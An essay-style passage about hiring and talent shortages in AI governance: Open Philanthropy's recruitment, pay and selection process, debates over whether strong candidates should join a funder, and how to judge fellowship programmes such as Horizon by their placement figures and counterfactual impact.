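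The starting salary for a senior program associate working on US policy in Washington was 32% higher in summer 2026 than in 2023, before adjusting for inflation. In the 2023 thread, a forum user called Linch criticised the funder's pay, noting that some comparable nonprofits paid more and that Bay Area transit police could earn $203,000. Philip Zealley of the recruiting team answered that the funder aimed for the 75th percentile of pay at large foundations and did not want pay to be the main reason people joined or left.

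### How the funder chooses

Applicants for the 2025 adviser jobs first answered short questions. Those who did well took a written test, then interviewed with the hiring manager, and then had a final round of interviews. The funder checked references last. In 2023, Zealley said the process often took two or three months and that only finalists received personal feedback.

The short questions are a quick way to check motivation and relevant experience, but applicants can now get AI to draft the answers. In 2026 the funder warned that it might use AI to detect such answers, though a person would make every decision. A work test shows how someone reasons and writes about a realistic problem. Zealley said that the funder gave these tests a lot of weight and anonymised them, which makes it harder for a famous university or a mutual friend to influence the marker. But a test can't show whether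 a congressional office will return the candidate's calls. Interviews give some idea of how a person handles disagreement, and former colleagues can say whether the person changed a policy or only worked nearby. The adviser jobs depended on relationships and past results, so the funder probably learned more about those candidates from the later steps than from the test.

Zealley said only a minority of recruits came through referrals or active networking, though he had no exact data. Contacts still helped some people, such as Abbey Chaver, who funds AI security work on the governance team. She happened to meet Lawsen at a conference, and he put her on the funder's recruitment list.

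### Should good candidates go elsewhere?

In the 2023 thread, a forum user called Austin also described Open Philanthropy as "the Harvard of EA orgs" and had heard leaders of other organisations complain that their best candidates kept going there. Austin asked when someone who cares about catastrophic risks should decide not to join. Zealley replied that it depended too much on the person to give a general answer.

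Another commenter's reasons were that Open Philanthropy was too cautious and too friendly with AI companies, and that a junior recruit was unlikely to change that from within. The commenter added that so many people wanted to work there that the second-best applicant might do nearly as well, but there might be no one to replace a recruit who would otherwise have founded an organisation.

Levin, four months into the job, disagreed with most of this. He wrote that none of his colleagues working on AI felt good about the status quo. They had spent time finding more signatories for the Center for AI Safety's public statement on AI risk, which he considered quite disruptive. He accepted that Open Philanthropy recruited more easily than many other groups, though perhaps less easily than the leading AI companies. But he thought its recruits were hard to replace because the jobs "require a fairly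 rare combination of traits".

His account of a working day in 2026 suggests some of the traits, though he didn't list them. He questioned an applicant for a large grant, discussed a possible joint investigation with another funder, agreed with a grantee on what would count as success, and spent two hours writing up a recommendation. He also tried to ask early which piece of evidence would most change his mind about a proposal, then looked for it. Someone who writes excellent analysis but dislikes difficult conversations would be bad at much of this. Cotra added that the job was hard for people too attached to perfection and to neatly justified decisions.

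Levin admitted that he risked flattering himself, but colleagues who had run hiring rounds supported him. Muehlhauser said that in each of about four rounds, he would probably have made fewer hires or none without the top few applicants. Eli Rose, who worked on a different team, reported the same pattern but suspected that the funder's standards had been somewhat too high, which would explain some of the scarcity.

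Austin's worry is also more serious if very few people have the right traits, because another organisation then loses more when one of them joins a funder. Levin showed why a recruit might matter a great deal to Open Philanthropy, but not that the same person would do less good elsewhere. Hazell's case is somewhat reassuring because he had no other AI safety job to turn down, but the people rival employers complained about losing did.

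Levin was more convincing about junior staff. He said that senior colleagues engaged with their views and sometimes changed their minds, and that new hires could shape strategy because AI was changing so fast. Another recent recruit to Muehlhauser's team agreed, and found that the hardest part was taking so much responsibility. Levin was leading US policy work within two years. But in 2023 the funder wanted generalists who already broadly accepted its goals and premises, and Muehlhauser said that someone who thoroughly rejected the team's approach, without a persuasive alternative, might not fit.

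Catherine Brewer, another grantmaker on the governance team, gave a fuller answer to Austin's question in 2025. She too had found colleagues willing to change their minds when she was very junior, and within her first year she had designed a call for proposals on testing AI systems. But grantmakers have less time than researchers to keep up with new work, so their opinions can become outdated. They may wait years to learn whether a grant helped, and friends may use a social walk to pitch projects to them. She also found the funder slow because a few busy senior people had to approve grants, though she added in May 2026 that this was no longer accurate.

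Brewer thought people should do the work themselves if they were sure which problem mattered most, expected to be extremely good at it and believed that the details were crucial. Others, in Brewer's view, should at least consider grantmaking, especially if they could find people whose work would be within "an order of magnitude or two" of their own. A grantmaker who funds 100 people, each a tenth as effective as the grantmaker would be, gets ten times as much done as by working alone. This is true only if those people would not have been funded anyway, which is more likely if grantmakers are as scarce as Muehlhauser believes.

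## How Levin's view compares with other accounts of the talent shortage

Coefficient Giving has been unusually open about its trouble finding staff. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek (2026) looked for evidence from the rest of the field. In late April 2026 she collected every post and document on hiring needs and training programmes that she could find from roughly the previous three years. She also drew on five unpublished interviews with senior operations staff and on conversations with people in other jobs. Levin was one of ten people who gave her feedback, but she didn't publish their comments, so the review is not evidence of his views.

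### What the 2026 review found

On governance, Żurek concluded that organisations most want experienced political operators and people who combine technical understanding with knowledge of policy. She based this on unpublished data and was less certain about governance than about any other part of the field. Hiring is difficult partly because US policy jobs usually require living in Washington, and some government posts also require citizenship, a security clearance or a degree in law or policy.

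Senior operations staff also seemed very scarce. An organisation looking for a head of operations or a chief of staff usually wants someone who has done similar work before and cares about AI risk, but it mostly finds people who meet only one of these criteria. Leaving such a job empty can stop the organisation from growing, because nobody has time to run recruitment or set up the systems that a larger staff needs.

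Żurek used Hazell's estimate that 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide fund AI safety work, distributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. She also asked an unnamed governance grantmaker why so few grantmakers had worked in advocacy. The grantmaker said that senior people often do more good in their existing jobs, and that recruits from outside the field don't always work out. The grantmaker also thought advocacy teaches less than people expect, because advocates rarely learn which of their actions made a difference. Żurek noted that the grantmaker had entered the profession early. Levin's team evidently valued outside experience more highly by 2025, when it advertised for people with long records in federal policy.

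She found only anecdotes about founders and leaders. She had heard of a few organisations that had spent a long time looking for a leader, and she guessed that the field could use more founders. But she thought there might already be enough potential founders who lacked support.

Żurek acknowledged that all this evidence was weak. She had been around AI safety for only four months, and she relied heavily on a few people who publish a lot, especially Coefficient Giving's grantmakers and the staff of MATS. Hazell supplied part of the evidence on grantmakers and also commented on the review. Żurek's conclusion that grantmakers are scarce therefore largely restates what Levin's colleagues had already said and adds little independent support.

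### The same gaps in 2023

The most comprehensive public account of governance hiring that Żurek could find was three years old. It drew on Sam Clarke's interviews with a few people hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. They all wanted people who could develop policy by writing concrete proposals for what a government or company should do. Few candidates could do this well, because it takes both a broad sense of whether a policy would help and detailed knowledge of how an institution would carry it out. Some AI companies also wanted people who could build support for such proposals among their own staff.

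Clarke's interviewees also complained that some junior researchers put too much effort into learning which organisation was working on what, and too little into their writing or into learning facts about law and government. Levin's five steps for building expertise, which involve drafting and testing a detailed proposal, suit this diagnosis well because they are good practice for the job the interviewees struggled to fill.

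In December of that year, *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See* (Hazell, 2023) described twelve kinds of people Hazell hoped would apply for Open Philanthropy's career-transition grants. He based the list partly on conversations with many governance experts. Eleven of the twelve already had a profession or an academic specialism. They included a chip engineer interested in hardware policy, a national security expert who knew about treaties, a lawyer, an economist who studied growth and a Washington veteran with a record of changing policy. The exception was someone with the research and writing skills for journalism. Hazell said he had left out many other promising types, and he didn't estimate how many people of each type the field needed.

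### Why a field can reject most applicants and still lack staff

GovAI has also come to emphasise experience. In a 2026 advert for a Talent Program Manager, it wrote that much of what the field needs most is experienced people, such as research supervisors, communications leads and policy advisers, who have useful skills but often know little about AI governance and can't see a clear way in. Yet GovAI accepts only about 0.5% of applicants to its three-month fellowship, which implies 12,000 to 14,000 applications for each cohort of 60 to 70 places.

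Both things can be true because experienced staff limit how many beginners an organisation can take on. John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, mostly about technical work. They said a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well. Organisations without enough supervisors therefore hire people who can work almost alone. They also rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues, since they have little time to help a new hire who struggles.

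Suppose an organisation has four senior staff who can each supervise three juniors, and 1,000 people apply for the 12 junior places. Another 1,000 applicants might change who gets those places, but the organisation could still take only 12. One more senior recruit would let it take three more juniors.

Imperfect selection makes the waste worse. Żurek pointed out that even the best assessments correlate only moderately with later job performance, so programmes must be turning away some people who would have done well. At least a few governance fellowships had accepted fewer people than they had room for, which suggests that many applicants don't meet the standard or that the programmes can't tell which ones do.

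Teichman, who had fewer interviews on governance, found that the field mainly lacked people with both policy knowledge and direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how regulation works. Much of this is hard to learn from reading, so the interviewees recommended placing trainees in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks instead of giving them policy projects to do in isolation.

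In 2025, Chris Clay blamed part of the shortage on training programmes, most of which select and train researchers. Someone who is good at research but would be outstanding in government may therefore be rejected, and may conclude that there is no other way into the field. Meanwhile, successful researchers end up in management and advocacy jobs that use their second-best skills. An experienced hiring manager replied that it is easier to teach a technical person to manage people than to teach a manager enough to set technical priorities. That is a good reason to promote researchers within a research team, but a much weaker reason to choose them for jobs in Washington, where the missing skill is knowledge of government.

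Levin's 2022 advice to try technical research first would have made Clay's problem worse. His 2023 recommendation of governance was still aimed at people early in their careers, while the other accounts mostly describe a shortage of experienced people. Those who follow it join the largest group of job seekers, at least at first. It could still be good advice, since some of them will be able to supervise others in a few years, but it does little for organisations that need supervisors now.

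Levin has not published a ranking of the kinds of people the field lacks, so other comparisons depend on his scattered remarks. In a 2023 comment, he agreed that the time and talent of group and event organisers were scarce, and he thought adding to the supply was "really valuable". This fits Żurek's later finding that organisations struggle to hire people who run programmes and build the field.

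### How to judge a talent programme

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a fellowship that addresses the lack of government experience by placing specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks for up to two years. According to its call for applications, reposted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), fellows train remotely and part-time from January to March, then spend a weekend meeting policy experts in Washington. They choose which hosts to approach, and Horizon helps with introductions and interview preparation. The host directs their work, but Horizon pays them. The base salary for an ordinary fellow is $130,000. Horizon has also added a senior level, which pays at least $190,000, for people with 12 or more years of experience.

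Michael Dickens, who is concerned about AI, doubts that this helps. For *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), he reviewed many organisations, including Horizon, spending an hour or two on each. He asked whether six AI-related accomplishments that Horizon had highlighted from its fellows would reduce existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction. He thought three were perhaps marginally useful, one was irrelevant and two were likely harmful, including an article arguing that people shouldn't worry about existential risk. He put the chance that the world would be better off without Horizon at 55%.

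When Hazell recommended Horizon to donors in 2025, Dickens asked him about these doubts. Levin, who had also recommended donating, answered too, speaking for himself. He thought fellows' public work was a poor measure of Horizon, or of almost any talent programme. He preferred to look at where participants end up shortly afterwards and to judge subjectively how good they are. He considered Horizon "objectively strong" on placements. He had also spent some time assessing the fellows and thought they were good on average, but he could share little of the evidence and acknowledged that this made his answer less satisfying.

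Dickens replied to Levin that he already believed the fellows were talented and that Horizon placed them well. He worried that they might not use their positions to reduce existential risk, and he thought their public work was more relevant to that question.

Dickens was right that Levin's measures leave this out. A talented person in an influential office can spend two years on something unrelated to extreme risks, or help defeat a useful law. But six highlighted pieces of work can't show what most fellows do. Congressional staff and civil servants do much of their work in private or under someone else's name, so a list of publications tends to overrepresent fellows at think tanks.

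The argument returned later in 2025, when Mikhail Samin, in *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled*, warned that many people in AI safety wrongly assumed that Horizon's fellows and staff were worried about existential risk. He later added that some people had reported different experiences with a minority of the fellows and staff. The warning appeared on the EA Forum in *Samin's Shortform*, where a defender pointed out that Horizon doesn't claim to focus on existential risk. The defender thought donors should instead ask how closely expertise in technology policy correlates with the results they want, and doubted that an organisation could place fellows as successfully if it selected them for their concern about existential risk.

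A commenter on the LessWrong version suggested better questions to ask fellows: what they would tell a senator who asked what to know about AI, whether they could discuss a serious reading on the subject with a congressional staffer for 15 minutes, and what they would work on if given a free choice. The answers would be evidence about both ability and priorities, so they could help settle the disagreement between Levin and Dickens. Horizon could publish a summary of the answers without naming anyone.

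### What placement figures can show

Horizon's published figures mostly cover placement. According to a copy of another 2026 advert, Horizon's *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*, it has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and is training and placing 35 more in 2026, with a 100% placement rate. According to the call for applications that Binghamton University reposted, the rate is nearly 100%, and over 90% of alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government.

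These figures support Levin's claim that fellows end up in relevant jobs. The 90% is better evidence than the initial placement rate. Horizon pays fellows' salaries, so a host risks little by accepting one, whereas a later employer usually pays the salary itself. But neither figure shows whether the fellows are unusually good or what they work on.

The figures also can't show how many of these people would have worked in policy anyway. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes, including Horizon, and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. She argued that a placement adds to the field only if the person wouldn't otherwise have got there and the employer wouldn't have found someone equally good.

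We can put her argument into a formula. Suppose N people take part, a share p of them end up in the field, and a share q would have done so without the programme. Suppose also that employers would have filled a share r of the extra jobs equally well with other people. The programme then adds N × (p − q) × (1 − r) people to the field. The table applies this to a cohort of 35, with p at 90% and invented values for q and r.

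| Would have entered anyway (q) | Jobs others would have filled equally well (r) | People added |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 19.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 7 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.7 |

So the same 90% could mean adding about 20 people or fewer than one. Fellows who apply to Horizon are already interested in policy, which raises q. If people who understand both AI and government are as scarce as employers say, r should be fairly low.

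Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants just above the acceptance cutoff with those just below it, since assessors can barely tell them apart. A researcher could then check public records to see who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months later. Most cohorts are small, so several programmes would probably need to pool their data. Someone who had worked with another programme, ML4Good, objected that the best three participants in a group of 15 often matter more than the other 12 combined, and that the comparison would miss them. Thomas-Walters's answer to a similar objection was that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help.

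Funders may know more than they publish. In the same discussion, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but had never shared the results publicly. Levin's judgement of Horizon's fellows is equally hard for outsiders to check, and they have some reason to want to, because his employer had funded Horizon.

### From retreats to workshops

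Levin had written a post in favour of retreats for university groups, a type of programme he had run himself, but he withdrew his endorsement of the post on 24 August 2023. By then he thought these groups should mainly help people learn and become excellent at things the world needs, chiefly by creating welcoming places on campus to work and talk. His view came partly from what he thought had made the Harvard AI Safety Team successful. He also saw some merit in a critique of university EA groups that had linked to his post unfavourably.

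Retreats cost more than Levin had realised. He still thought groups should consider them, but wanted organisers to choose a particular audience and work out how the event would help them, rather than plan a general bonding weekend. His example was an event where early-career people who were interested in AI policy but had never spent time in Washington could meet people already working on it. He also thought "workshop" was usually a better name, because the events he had run included a lot of teaching and discussion of the subject.

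A defined audience makes an event easier to evaluate. The organiser of a Washington workshop can count how many participants later take policy jobs there, and compare them with suitable applicants who couldn't get a place. A few days of meetings can help a newcomer learn which offices to apply to and whether the work would suit them, though they can't replace experience in government.

Levin's example was again for people starting out, but organisers could use the same approach for experienced professionals. Żurek thought the field had nothing for them that worked on the scale of university groups. GovAI has suggested its new talent manager might try a programme for senior visitors.
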